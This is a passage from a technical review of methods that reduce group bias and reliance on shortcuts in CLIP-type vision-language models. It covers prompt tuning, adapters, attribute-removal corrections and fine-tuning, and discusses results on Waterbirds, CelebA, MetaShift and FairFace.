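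The group sizes cancel when one adds up the weights in a group, so the share of the class's total weight that goes to group $g$ is

$$\frac{\exp[\eta(1-\bar p_g)]}{\sum_{k}\exp[\eta(1-\bar p_k)]}$$

In the example, the 56 images get 92% of the weight. If training raises their average probability to 0.8 while the other group stays at 0.9, their share falls to 62%, and it reaches one half when both groups are equally hard. GroupDRO also gives the harder group more weight, but it builds up its weights by multiplication over many steps, whereas DPT computes new weights from the current predictions.

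DPT re-estimates the weights in every batch and moves each one 30% of the way from its old value to the new estimate. This smoothing is probably necessary because Jiang and colleagues use batches of 64 on Waterbirds, and if the images are drawn at random, 47% of such batches contain no waterbird on land. They found that values of $\eta$ between 5 and 10 work well and that much larger ones can hurt. They give the softmax temperature as 30, but this must be a multiplier, equivalent to $\tau \approx 0.033$ in the zero-shot formula, because dividing cosine similarities by 30 would keep every two-class probability between 0.48 and 0.52.

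Their results, as worst-group accuracy with the average in brackets:

| Encoder and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 43.2 (84.0) | 82.9 (85.8) | 90.8 (96.2) |
| ViT-L/14, CoOp | 58.4 (90.8) | 23.9 (94.4) | 90.8 (96.6) |
| ViT-L/14, DPT | 86.5 (90.2) | 88.4 (89.7) | 93.8 (96.0) |
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 40.0 (77.0) | 62.7 (73.5) | 84.6 (95.1) |
| ResNet-50, CoOp | 49.1 (84.3) | 32.2 (95.3) | 83.1 (94.1) |
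| ResNet-50, DPT | 81.2 (83.3) | 90.0 (91.0) | 87.7 (93.4) |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are far too large to be noise, but the gain on MetaShift could be, because three points on 65 images of outdoor cats is about two images. With ALIGN, DPT scored 84.6% on MetaShift, better than CoOp but below the 89.2% that ALIGN reached without further training.

The gap between DPT and CoOp depends heavily on which paper's CoOp result is used. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, Jiang and colleagues report 58.4% for CoOp, while Kim and colleagues report 76.8%. Phan and colleagues report 84.3% for ordinary training of a text prompt on a higher-resolution version of the same encoder. Jiang and colleagues gave nearly all their baselines the same learning rate and number of epochs, which may have left some of them undertrained. GroupDRO applied to prompts with true group labels is a better comparison. In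 the same setup, it reached 87.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA with ViT-L/14, about a point above DPT.

DPT is also quick to train because it works from saved image embeddings. On ViT-L/14 it took 4.7 minutes on Waterbirds and 9.3 on CelebA, compared with 30 and 270 minutes for Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter. Its main restriction is that someone has to name the spurious attribute and CLIP has to be able to recognise it, so it cannot correct unknown shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues suggest using it for known problems such as gender, age or skin colour.

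### One prompt per group

Kim and colleagues leave the weighting simple and change the number of prompts. GroupCoOp learns a separate prompt $t_i$ for each group $i$, so on Waterbirds two prompts end in "waterbird" and two in "landbird". With $f$ for the text encoder, the model predicts the group of an image with embedding $u$ by a softmax over all groups:

$$p(g_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f(t_i), u))}{\sum_{k}\exp(\cos(f(t_k), u))}$$

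Training minimises the cross-entropy of this group prediction on batches with equal numbers of images from each group. Kim and colleagues label the training images by group with a small classifier fitted on a group-labelled validation set. At test time, the method finds the nearest group prompt and returns that group's class. Confusing a waterbird on land with a waterbird on water raises the training loss but does not affect test accuracy, because both groups have the same class.

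An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a picture of a gull in a forest has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the prompt for waterbirds on land, 0.26 with landbirds on land, 0.22 with waterbirds on water and 0.18 with landbirds on water. GroupCoOp predicts "waterbird". Plain CoOp has only one prompt per class, and if skewed training has placed those prompts near the two large groups, it compares 0.22 with 0.26 and predicts "landbird". When a class's images form two distant clusters, GroupCoOp can represent each cluster with its own prompt, which addresses the failure that Zhang and Ré describe.

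Berg and colleagues use adversarial training to try to make the scores independent of the attribute. GroupCoOp does nearly the opposite, learning to recognise the attribute and then ignoring it when naming the class.

Kim and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, again with averages in brackets:

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
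|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 (92.2) | 74.0 (81.9) | 25.7 (87.3) | 62.1 (71.9) |
| Zero-shot, groups named by hand | 55.9 (87.8) | 70.8 (82.6) | 27.4 (85.5) | 72.4 (81.8) |
| CoOp, shared vectors | 63.4 (96.3) | 44.3 (95.2) | 76.8 (97.2) | 36.1 (94.3) |
| CoOp, vectors per class | 65.0 (96.1) | 43.5 (95.2) | 74.4 (97.2) | 34.8 (94.5) |
| GroupCoOp | 84.9 (86.7) | 90.3 (92.2) | 87.6 (90.7) | 89.4 (90.5) |

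Separate vectors for each class did not help the worst group, so the improvement does not come from having more prompts. Writing the group into a prompt by hand helped in only some of the reported results and never came near the learned version. With true group labels on ResNet-50, GroupCoOp reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, so using guessed labels hurt its performance only slightly. A linear probe trained on the same groups came within a point of GroupCoOp, which suggests that predicting groups matters most.

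The method helps less when the data have no strong shortcut. On BREEDS Living-17 it scored 76.0% and CoOp scored 72.0%, but CoOp's standard deviation over three runs was 6 points. On Nonliving-26, a companion benchmark of objects, it scored 67.3%, the same as CoOp with class-specific vectors.

On ViT-L/14, GroupCoOp scores about one point higher than DPT on both Waterbirds and CelebA. This difference is too small to show which method is better, because GroupCoOp's standard deviations are also about one point and the two papers start from different zero-shot scores. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, GroupCoOp leads by 3.7 points. However, DPT does not need the group-labelled validation images that GroupCoOp uses to guess its training labels.

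### Prompts in the image encoder

Visual prompts change the image embedding, so they could in principle train the encoder to ignore the background, but little of the evidence for this comes from vision-language models. A survey, *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), found that most prompt methods against social bias work on the text side or on the alignment between text and images. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) is an exception. It places prompts at the layers of a CLIP-type image encoder and uses a small network to adapt them to each image.

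The two visual-prompt methods with the best-known Waterbirds scores both use a frozen ViT-B/16 that has no text encoder and classifies images with a trained linear layer, so their scores don't measure CLIP's performance.

The first of them, controllable prompt tuning (CPT) by Phan and colleagues, uses true group labels and tries to keep the losses of all groups equal, where GroupDRO concentrates on the worst one. At each step it turns the group losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$ into shares $p_i = e^{\ell_i}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. The entropy of these shares is highest when all the losses are equal. The update that raises the entropy fastest gives the gradient of group $i$ the coefficient

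$$p_i\Big(\log p_i - \sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

With one group at a loss of 2.0 and three at 0.5, the shares are 0.60 and 0.13, and the coefficients are $+0.36$ for the first group and $-0.12$ for each of the others. Applying these coefficients directly would equalise the losses partly by making the good groups worse. CPT therefore uses non-negative weights that sum to one, chosen to bring the update as close as possible to this direction without increasing the worst group's loss. A second condition limits how much worse the other groups may get. With four groups, this is a linear programme with four unknowns, which takes little time to solve. When the losses are nearly equal, the method averages the gradients.

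The method is "controllable" through a vector $c$, which multiplies the group losses before the steps above. In a one-epoch test on CelebA, doubling the entry of $c$ for blond men raised their accuracy from 91.7% to 95.6% and lowered other men's accuracy from 93.4% to 91.1%.

On the image-only ViT-B/16, CPT reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA, with averages of 96.3% and 93.2%. The number of prompts hardly mattered, and a single vector per layer still gave 92.9% on Waterbirds. On CLIP, Phan and colleagues applied the same loss to text prompts:

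| Waterbirds, text prompts on CLIP | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.6 (85.7) | 84.3 (97.4) |
| GroupDRO | 76.7 (81.0) | 90.5 (95.8) |
| CPT, equal $c$ | 79.8 (81.8) | 91.9 (95.6) |
| CPT, $c$ raised for the large groups | 78.4 (83.3) | 90.2 (97.0) |

GroupDRO produced most of the improvement over ordinary training, and CPT added 1.4 to 3.1 points. With CLIP's own ViT-B/16, CPT's text prompts reached 89.2%, 4.3 points below the image-only model of the same size. The two setups differ in pretraining, prompt position and classifier, so the comparison doesn't show that visual prompts are better than text prompts.

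Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, use the same approach without group labels for the training images. Their method, D2CP, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to break each picture down into separate visual concepts, from which it estimates the spurious attribute. It then trains two sets of visual prompts, one for the class and one for the attribute, on a single frozen encoder, so each image has two feature vectors, $h^y$ and $h^a$. Each vector has its own linear classifier, with weights $W^y$ and $W^a$ respectively.

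Before classifying, D2CP removes from each feature vector whatever the other classifier uses. Let the columns of $B$ be an orthonormal basis of the rows of $W^a$. Then

$$P^a = I - BB^\top, \qquad \tilde h^y = P^a h^y$$

and $\tilde h^a = P^y h^a$ in the same way. If the attribute classifier looked only along the first axis, the features $(3, 4)$ would become $(0, 4)$. The second projection is there because an attribute classifier trained on skewed data also picks up class information, and removing its directions would then damage the class features. Since $W^a$ has only two rows, each projection deletes at most two of the 768 dimensions. Information about the background that lies in other dimensions survives, and GroupDRO on the guessed groups has to deal with it.

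D2CP reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 82.2% on MetaShift. Zhao and colleagues report that its Waterbirds and CelebA scores are the best among the methods they list that don't use group labels in training. However, they copied most of the other scores from papers that use different backbones, including CLIP, which weakens the comparison. They also chose when to stop training each model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. Their average accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds counts every test image equally, so it isn't comparable with CPT's 96.3%, which is a weighted average.

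The ablation results are more mixed than the headline result. Training a single branch on the guessed attribute labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on Waterbirds. Adding the second branch and the projections lowered it to 83.3% on Waterbirds and from 75.9% to 71.8% on MetaShift, but raised it by 4.3 points on CelebA. The projections helped on every dataset only when combined with a further set of guessed groups from another method, XRM. With true attribute labels, the two-branch design reached 90.4% on Waterbirds without XRM, so its success seems to depend on label quality. The method is also more sensitive than CPT to the number of prompts. On MetaShift, using 15 vectors per layer instead of 10 lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 67.0%, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

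Zhao and colleagues report about 94,000 trained parameters, or 0.11% of the encoder. CPT trains the same number with a single set of visual prompts, so the figure covers only one branch. Training both branches takes about 187,000 parameters, not counting the diffusion model, which probably takes most of the computation to train.

### What a text prompt leaves unchanged

CoOp, DPT, GroupCoOp, Berg and colleagues' vectors and CPT on CLIP all train text vectors only. With two classes and one prompt for each, CLIP labels an image "waterbird" if

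$$u \cdot (\hat v_{\text{waterbird}} - \hat v_{\text{landbird}}) > 0$$

where $\hat v$ is a class embedding scaled to length one. Training can choose the direction in brackets, but the image embedding $u$ stays as it was. If the embedding of a gull in a forest lies among those of forest birds, no choice of direction will separate them. Several prompts per class allow a boundary with corners, but they classify the same points.

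Jiang and colleagues conclude from their results that CLIP's frozen image features are good enough for a robust classifier. This is largely true on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it depends on the encoder. With the same loss and number of prompt vectors, Phan and colleagues' text prompts reached 79.8% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and 91.9% with the larger ViT-L/14. Most of that twelve-point difference probably comes from better image embeddings, which text prompts don't change.

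In search, information about gender therefore remains in the stored image embeddings. Berg and colleagues' vectors reduce the skew only for queries that include them. Someone who searches the same archive without the vectors, or with a photograph as the query, gets the original ranking.

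## How do adapters reduce group bias?

Unlike a text prompt, an adapter changes the image embedding. The small two-layer network described earlier can in principle move the embedding of a gull in a forest closer to those of other waterbirds, but it will do so only if the training loss rewards that.

### Why ordinary training is unreliable

Zhang and Ré first trained adapters with ordinary cross-entropy on CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.6% to 60.8%, and average accuracy rose from 92.2% to 96.0%. On CelebA, average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 94.2%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.0% to 36.1%.

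How bad the CelebA result looks depends on zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on the worst group. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this was only 55.0%, and ordinary training of an adapter that also transforms the text embeddings raised it slightly, to 60.6%. In both papers, the worst group was still more than 30 points below the average after adapter training.

Zhang and Ré attribute the failure of adapters trained with cross-entropy to the distance between groups of the same class in the embedding space. Cross-entropy gives each image a single target, the embedding of its class, and the pull on a group is proportional to the group's size. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA training images, so the adapter can lower the average loss by separating women from men without moving the embeddings of blond men.

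To check this, they measured the average cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between images of the same class but different groups. Across several CLIP encoders, worst-group accuracy was higher when the groups were closer together, and ordinary training on CelebA could fail to bring them closer. This is only a correlation, and groups might instead end up close together because the adapter classifies them correctly.

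Zhang and Ré's test of the simplest version of Tip-Adapter, which copies the class of the most similar training image, also fits this explanation. This version's accuracy on CelebA was 91.1% on average but 19.4% on the worst group, apparently because the training faces most similar to a blond man's are those of men with other hair colours.

### Contrastive adapting

Their remedy, contrastive adapting, adds a loss that pulls distant images of the same class together directly. Before training, the method computes every embedding once and guesses a class for each training image without using the labels. Comparing the guesses with the true labels then supplies the training examples:

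- An anchor $u$ is an image whose guess was wrong.
- Its positives are $P$ images of the same class whose guesses were right.
- Its negatives are $M$ images from other classes, drawn at random from the $M^*$ whose embeddings are most similar to the anchor's.

With $s(u, v)$ for the cosine similarity between the adapted embeddings of $u$ and $v$, the supervised contrastive loss for one anchor is

$$\ell_{\text{con}}(u) = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{s(u,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(u,p)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{s(u,m)/\tau}}$$

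where $\tau = 0.1$. The loss is low when the anchor is more similar to its positives than to its negatives.

The contrastive loss only arranges images relative to each other, but classification also needs each image to be near the right class embedding. Each training step therefore includes a second update, with ordinary cross-entropy on 128 images. Here the method repeats misclassified images until each class has as many of them as correctly classified ones. Otherwise the large groups would dominate the cross-entropy and could undo what the contrastive loss achieved.

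The guesses that stand in for group labels are CLIP's zero-shot predictions on most benchmarks. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré got better validation results by instead sorting the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes. On CelebA, the two clusters roughly match gender. Jiang and colleagues found that clustering CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings recovered gender with at least 95.5% accuracy in every group.

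If the mostly male cluster stands for "not blond", the model misclassifies a blond man in it, so he becomes an anchor in the training step. His positives are blond women, and his negatives are the people with other hair colours whose embeddings are most like his, presumably mostly men.

To keep the arithmetic short, take one positive with a similarity of 0.5 and four negatives with a similarity of 0.8 each (the figures are invented). The loss is

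$$-\ln\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + 4e^{8}} = 4.40$$

The update changes the adapter's weights so that his embedding moves towards the blond woman's and away from the four men's. If training swaps his similarity to the woman with his similarity to the men, the loss falls to 0.18. He shares his hair colour with the woman and his gender with the men, so the adapter can lower this loss only by giving hair colour more weight than gender.

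In the cross-entropy update, the method repeats the 1,387 images of blond men until there are as many as the 22,880 images of blond women, so each image of a blond man appears about 16 times as often as each image of a blond woman. If the clusters matched gender exactly, blond men would make up 13% of the images in this update instead of 0.9%.

Zhang and Ré use 2,048 positives and 2,048 negatives per anchor, and on both datasets they draw the negatives from the 4,096 most similar images. On CelebA, these are a small part of the 138,503 images of people who are not blond. On Waterbirds, neither class has 4,096 training images, so the limit excludes nothing and the negatives are a random sample of the other class. The exact numbers are not critical, since even one positive and one negative per anchor gave much better worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification on both datasets.

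The method needs both its upsampled cross-entropy loss and its contrastive loss. Over five CLIP encoders on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy averaged 83.3% with both losses, 65.4% with cross-entropy alone and 56.3% with the contrastive loss alone. Results with the contrastive loss alone were also very unstable. On ViT-B/32, accuracy was 23.1%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points.

On ResNet-50, upsampled cross-entropy alone reached 56.3%, below the 60.8% from ordinary training, so repeating the wrongly guessed images did not help by itself. Poor guesses may be the reason. Zhu and colleagues found that CLIP's zero-shot mistakes on Waterbirds included only 26 of the 56 waterbirds on land (46.4%), and that 84% of the images flagged as belonging to a rare group did not. Zhang and Ré's clusters on this dataset may have been better or worse.

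### Results, and where a plain adapter wins

The table gives the worst-group accuracy that Zhang and Ré report, with the average in brackets. CIFAR-10.02 combines two collections of small photographs of the same ten classes, and each group contains the photographs of one class from one collection.

| Benchmark and encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Plain adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
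| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 (92.2) | 7.9 (93.5) | 60.8 (96.0) | 83.7 (89.4) |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0 (81.9) | 11.9 (94.7) | 36.1 (94.2) | 90.0 (90.7) |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 6.0 (86.7) | 53.3 (90.8) | 70.7 (94.0) | 62.0 (90.9) |
| CIFAR-10.02, ResNet-50 | 39.1 (69.9) | 51.3 (77.7) | 68.8 (86.0) | 60.7 (80.9) |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 (87.3) | 65.9 (97.6) | 78.4 (97.8) | 86.9 (96.2) |
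| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 (71.9) | 28.3 (94.7) | 36.7 (94.2) | 84.6 (90.4) |
| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 4.0 (86.6) | 84.0 (98.6) | 82.7 (98.2) | 80.0 (97.5) |
| CIFAR-10.02, ViT-L/14 | 72.0 (93.2) | 87.5 (96.1) | 87.0 (96.9) | 82.2 (96.1) |

Contrastive adapting performs far better than the other methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, it also raised the worst-group accuracy of five other encoders, including two from CLOOB, a variant of CLIP, from between 24.1% and 47.0% zero-shot to between 80.7% and 85.8%.

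On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, the plain adapter does better than the contrastive one with both encoders, and a linear probe also does better than the contrastive adapter with ViT-L/14. If the worst group in Living-17 has 50 images, the difference between the adapters is a little over one image with ViT-L/14 and about four with ResNet-50. With ResNet-50, the plain adapter beat the contrastive one on five of the paper's seven image benchmarks, including one of satellite photographs and a second benchmark from BREEDS.

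Zhang and Ré attribute this to the training data, since ordinary training works better when the groups are balanced. Balance can't be the whole explanation, because the largest group in CIFAR-10.02 has 4,039 images and the smallest 431. All five benchmarks seem to lack an obvious shortcut. A photograph's source doesn't help to tell a cat from a truck, so using it wouldn't lower the average loss. The contrastive loss then forces together images that a plain adapter could already classify.

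MetaShift is a harder case for contrastive adapting because it does have a shortcut, though a mild one. With ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 77.9% for contrastive adapting and 86.2% for zero-shot CLIP, while Jiang and colleagues report 74.3% and 84.6%. These drops amount to only five to seven more errors on the 65 images of outdoor cats, but average accuracy, which covers many more images, also fell by 6 to 10 points. The claim that contrastive adapting consistently improves on zero-shot classification holds for the nine benchmarks in the original paper, but not for MetaShift.

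Two simpler methods come close to the contrastive adapter on some datasets. On CelebA with ResNet-50, a linear probe trained on data balanced by the same guessed groups reached 89.6%, against 90.0% for the adapter. On Waterbirds, the best such probe reached only 63.9%.

Zhu and colleagues keep the adapter but replace the contrastive loss with one that predicts groups. They first remove the directions of the class names from each image embedding and train a classifier on what remains. This classifier has to rely on things like the background, so its mistakes are likely to come from rare groups. On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 80.4% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 44.3% of the images flagged this way.

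Their training loss then adds $\tau \ln\beta_g$ to the score of each group $g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's estimated share of the data. With $\tau = 1$ and the true shares, the loss adds $\ln(3498/56) \approx 4.1$ more to the score for landbirds on land than to the score for waterbirds on land. The adapter has to raise the rare group's own score by that much to compensate. At test time the added terms are removed, and the rare group keeps its higher score.

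| Adapter on ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.4 (96.7) | 60.6 (94.4) | 84.6 (93.9) |
| Group-prediction loss | 78.2 (91.8) | 91.5 (92.5) | 87.7 (93.4) |
| Contrastive adapting | 83.7 (89.4) | 90.0 (90.7) | 77.9 (85.5) |

The group-prediction loss did better than ordinary training on all three datasets and lowered average accuracy less than contrastive adapting did, but neither debiasing loss was best in every case.

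### The limit of a frozen embedding

An adapter can use only the information already in the embedding. Zhang and Ré expect this limit to matter most when the new images are very different from CLIP's pretraining data.

Their satellite benchmark may be an example. The task is to sort satellite photographs into 62 types of building or land use, and the groups are world regions. Zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50 averaged 13.2% accuracy, a plain adapter 43.6% and the contrastive adapter 41.9%. The worst region was within about three points of the average each time, so the main problem was low accuracy in every region. Only retraining the encoder on the same photographs would show whether the embeddings or the training method limited accuracy.

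### Residual adapters that remove an attribute

Adapters can also target stereotyped association, where there is no correct class to predict. Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, add a learned correction to each image embedding:

$$\bar u = u + Ru$$

Here $R$ is a single square matrix, with 262,144 entries for CLIP ViT-B/32. The corrected embedding $\bar u$ should stay close to $u$ but no longer reveal the person's race, age or gender.

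Training has two stages and uses 86,700 labelled faces from FairFace. In the first stage, a small classifier learns to predict the three attributes from the original embeddings. In the second, the classifier stays fixed and $R$ minimises

$$w_{\text{rec}}\,\|u - \bar u\|_2 + \sum_a \big( w_{\text{ent}} \max_k q_{a,k} - w_a\,\text{CE}_a \big)$$

where $q_{a,k}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to value $k$ of attribute $a$, and $\text{CE}_a$ is its cross-entropy on the true value. The first term keeps the embedding close to the original. The last term rewards wrong predictions, but by itself it just makes the classifier mistake women for men with high confidence, so the gender is still readable. The middle term discourages confident predictions of any kind.

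The weights of these terms matter a lot. If the classifier gives a woman a 95% probability of being male after the correction, her cross-entropy is 3.0 and the largest probability is 0.95. At an uninformative 50%, the figures are 0.69 and 0.5. Ignoring the reconstruction term, the loss is lower for the uninformative outcome only if $w_{\text{ent}}$ is more than about five times the gender weight. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a confident enough wrong answer can outweigh the middle term at any setting. This fits the criticism in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024), a paper on a rival method, that DeAR has many settings and is sensitive to them.

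On FairFace, DeAR reduced CLIP's gender MaxSkew@1000 from 0.29 to 0.17 for flattering captions and from 0.36 to 0.14 for unflattering ones. If the target is an even split, the second reduction means the favoured gender's share of the top thousand images fell from 72% to 58%. Race skew for unflattering captions fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

The gains were much smaller on PATA, a set of 4,934 web photographs of people in everyday scenes that Seth and colleagues collected because cropped faces give no context. Gender MaxSkew@100 for unflattering captions fell from 0.25 to 0.23, and race skew fell from 0.69 to 0.64. Some results got worse, such as race skew for flattering captions on FairFace, which rose from 0.48 to 0.59 with FLAVA, another vision-language model. Seth and colleagues attribute such increases to overcorrection, in which a different race becomes the favoured one.

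The correction also lowered CLIP's accuracy, from 58.1% to 55.8% on ImageNet and from 43.8% to 39.6% on recognising facial expressions. Removing the attributes one after another with separate corrections cut ImageNet accuracy much further, to 44.4%.

DeAR probably does not remove gender information from the embeddings, although its description implies that it does. Since $\bar u = (I + R)u$, anyone could recover $u$ from $\bar u$ unless $I + R$ is singular. Training only has to fool one fixed classifier, and a new classifier trained on the corrected embeddings might still predict gender.

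Seth and colleagues' experiment is also weak evidence that gender is separable. They trained a linear regression on pairs of images, one of a woman and one of a man, to predict the difference between the text embeddings of "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man". The error was tiny, but the target is the same vector for every pair, so a regression with an intercept could match it without using the images.

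### Text-side corrections

Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *SANER* that DeAR removes gender information even when the picture shows gender plainly, and needs attribute labels. Their adapter instead corrects the text embedding by adding the output of a two-layer network to it. They train the network on 170,624 image-caption pairs whose captions mention people.

For a caption such as "A woman is eating salad", the method creates a neutral version with "person" and two gendered versions with "woman" and "man". The main loss is the standard deviation of the neutral caption's similarities to the two gendered ones, so it is zero when the neutral caption is equally similar to both. Two other losses keep the original captions close to their old embeddings and matched to their photographs. The method needs a list of gendered words but no gender labels for the people in the pictures.

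On FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/16, the text adapter reduced gender MaxSkew@1000 for adjectives from 0.229 to 0.089, while Berg and colleagues' adversarial prompts reduced it to 0.123. The difference was larger for occupations, which the prompts had not been trained on. There the adapter cut the skew from 0.337 to 0.145 and the prompts only to 0.299. Much of the adapter's advantage probably comes from training on varied captions instead of ten adjectives. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (65.4% to 65.2%). The adapter reduced age skew much less, from 1.11 to 0.96 for adjectives.

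The corrected text encoder can also guide an image generator. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and prompts such as "A photo of a doctor", the imbalance between men and women fell from the equivalent of an 86:14 split to about 78:22. When a prompt named the gender, every picture matched it, whereas a method that deletes the gender direction from text embeddings produced a match only 58% of the time for women. As with text prompt tuning, searches that start from a photograph don't benefit.

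Whether correcting the image encoder or the text encoder works better seems to depend on the model. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) applied one method, which trains without attribute labels, to CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder and both together. Correcting the text encoder reduced skew more on ViT-B/16, while correcting the image encoder reduced it more on the higher-resolution ViT-L/14. Correcting both reduced skew by an amount between the two.

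### Adapters inside medical assistants

Some of the most recent work trains low-rank or similarly small updates in assistants that answer questions about medical images. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) uses LoRA to train 0.24% of a model's weights and argues that the low rank itself helps fairness. On this view, features specific to one demographic group would need a high-rank update, so a low-rank update must learn signs of disease shared by all groups.

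The benchmarks above give reason to doubt that a low rank keeps a model from learning shortcuts. A shortcut can be very simple. A two-class linear probe uses only one direction in the embedding space, yet on CelebA with ResNet-50 its worst-group accuracy was 11.9%. A low rank may well prevent overfitting on a small medical dataset, but the loss still has to discourage the shortcut.

*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small part of a medical assistant with a loss that also minimises the mutual information between the model's internal representations and patients' demographic attributes, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The aim is close to DeAR's, but the model learns its medical task at the same time. In tests on writing chest X-ray reports and answering questions about skin images, the method reduced the differences between demographic groups and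 improved the quality of the text.

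## How does fine-tuning the encoders reduce group bias, and when does it make it worse?

Fine-tuning an encoder changes which features it extracts from an image, so the new embedding can include information that the frozen one lacks and that text prompts and adapters cannot recover. Fine-tuning can also destroy useful features or make the model rely more on a shortcut.

Both effects appear in satellite photographs, where Zhang and Ré's adapters never exceeded 44% average accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a similar task with 62 categories, using only photographs of North America. On new North American photographs, full fine-tuning was more accurate than a linear probe on the frozen network, at 56.5% against 49.1%. On photographs of Africa and Europe, it was less accurate,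 at 32.0% against 36.6%.

### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues explain this reversal with a network of two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. Here $B$ is the pretrained feature extractor and $v$ is a new output layer, which starts at zero or at random values. With squared error, the gradient with respect to $B$ for one training example $(x, y)$ is

$$2\,(v^\top B x - y)\, v\, x^\top$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$ ($x^\top u = 0$), no update changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not those of very different inputs. Meanwhile, $v$ adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

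An invented example shows how fine-tuning can hurt accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the single pretrained feature is also $x_1 + x_2$, so the correct output weight is $v = 1$. Suppose also that every training input lies on the first axis. Linear probing finds $v = 1$ and is correct everywhere. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ in very small steps raises both $v$ and the feature's coefficient on $x_1$ until their product is 1. This gives $v \approx 0.79$ and the feature $1.27x_1 + x_2$, so the network computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$. That output fits all the training data but is 21% too low for any input on the second axis.

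The remedy is to train the linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, the probe already has zero error, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning does not change the feature. A real probe makes some errors, but fine-tuning still has less to correct than it would without the probe. Training the probe adds little compute.

Kumar and colleagues tested the three procedures on ten shifted datasets, using encoders pretrained with CLIP and other methods:

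| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Living-17, subclasses absent from training | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, trained on sketches, tested on other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the training data | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

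The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets, all except CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely replicate the training distribution. Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap, even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using the shifted test data (61.3% against 67.1% for the probe). On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar subclasses further than those of new ones, as the theory predicts. Training the probe before fine-tuning cut both movements by a factor of almost 20.

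Waterbirds tests a somewhat different failure from these experiments. Its neglected group is in the training set but is too small to affect the average loss much. Training a probe before fine-tuning still minimizes that average loss, and the probe may itself learn the background.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, compared a linear probe with probing followed by fine-tuning on Waterbirds, using CLIP ViT-B/16. With the usual 95% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 61.6% for the linear probe and 72.6% for probing followed by fine-tuning. When they removed every rare-group image from the training set, the scores fell to 24.5% and 23.8%. In these experiments, fine-tuning improved worst-group accuracy only when the training set included some images that broke the usual pairing of bird and background.

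### Retraining the whole network

When every weight is trainable, GroupDRO can change the encoder's features as well as the classifier. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA this way.

These gains are not easy to reproduce. When Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 end to end in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8% on Waterbirds, but only from 39.6% to 47.0% on CelebA. Training settings probably explain much of the difference from Sagawa and colleagues' gains, which depended on strong regularisation or early stopping.

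GroupDRO needs a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) replaces those labels with the mistakes of an ordinary network. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, JTT trains a network with the ordinary loss and collects the training images it misclassifies in an error set $\mathcal{E}$. It then trains a second network with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JTT}} = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{E}} \ell(x,y;\theta) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin\mathcal{E}} \ell(x,y;\theta)$$

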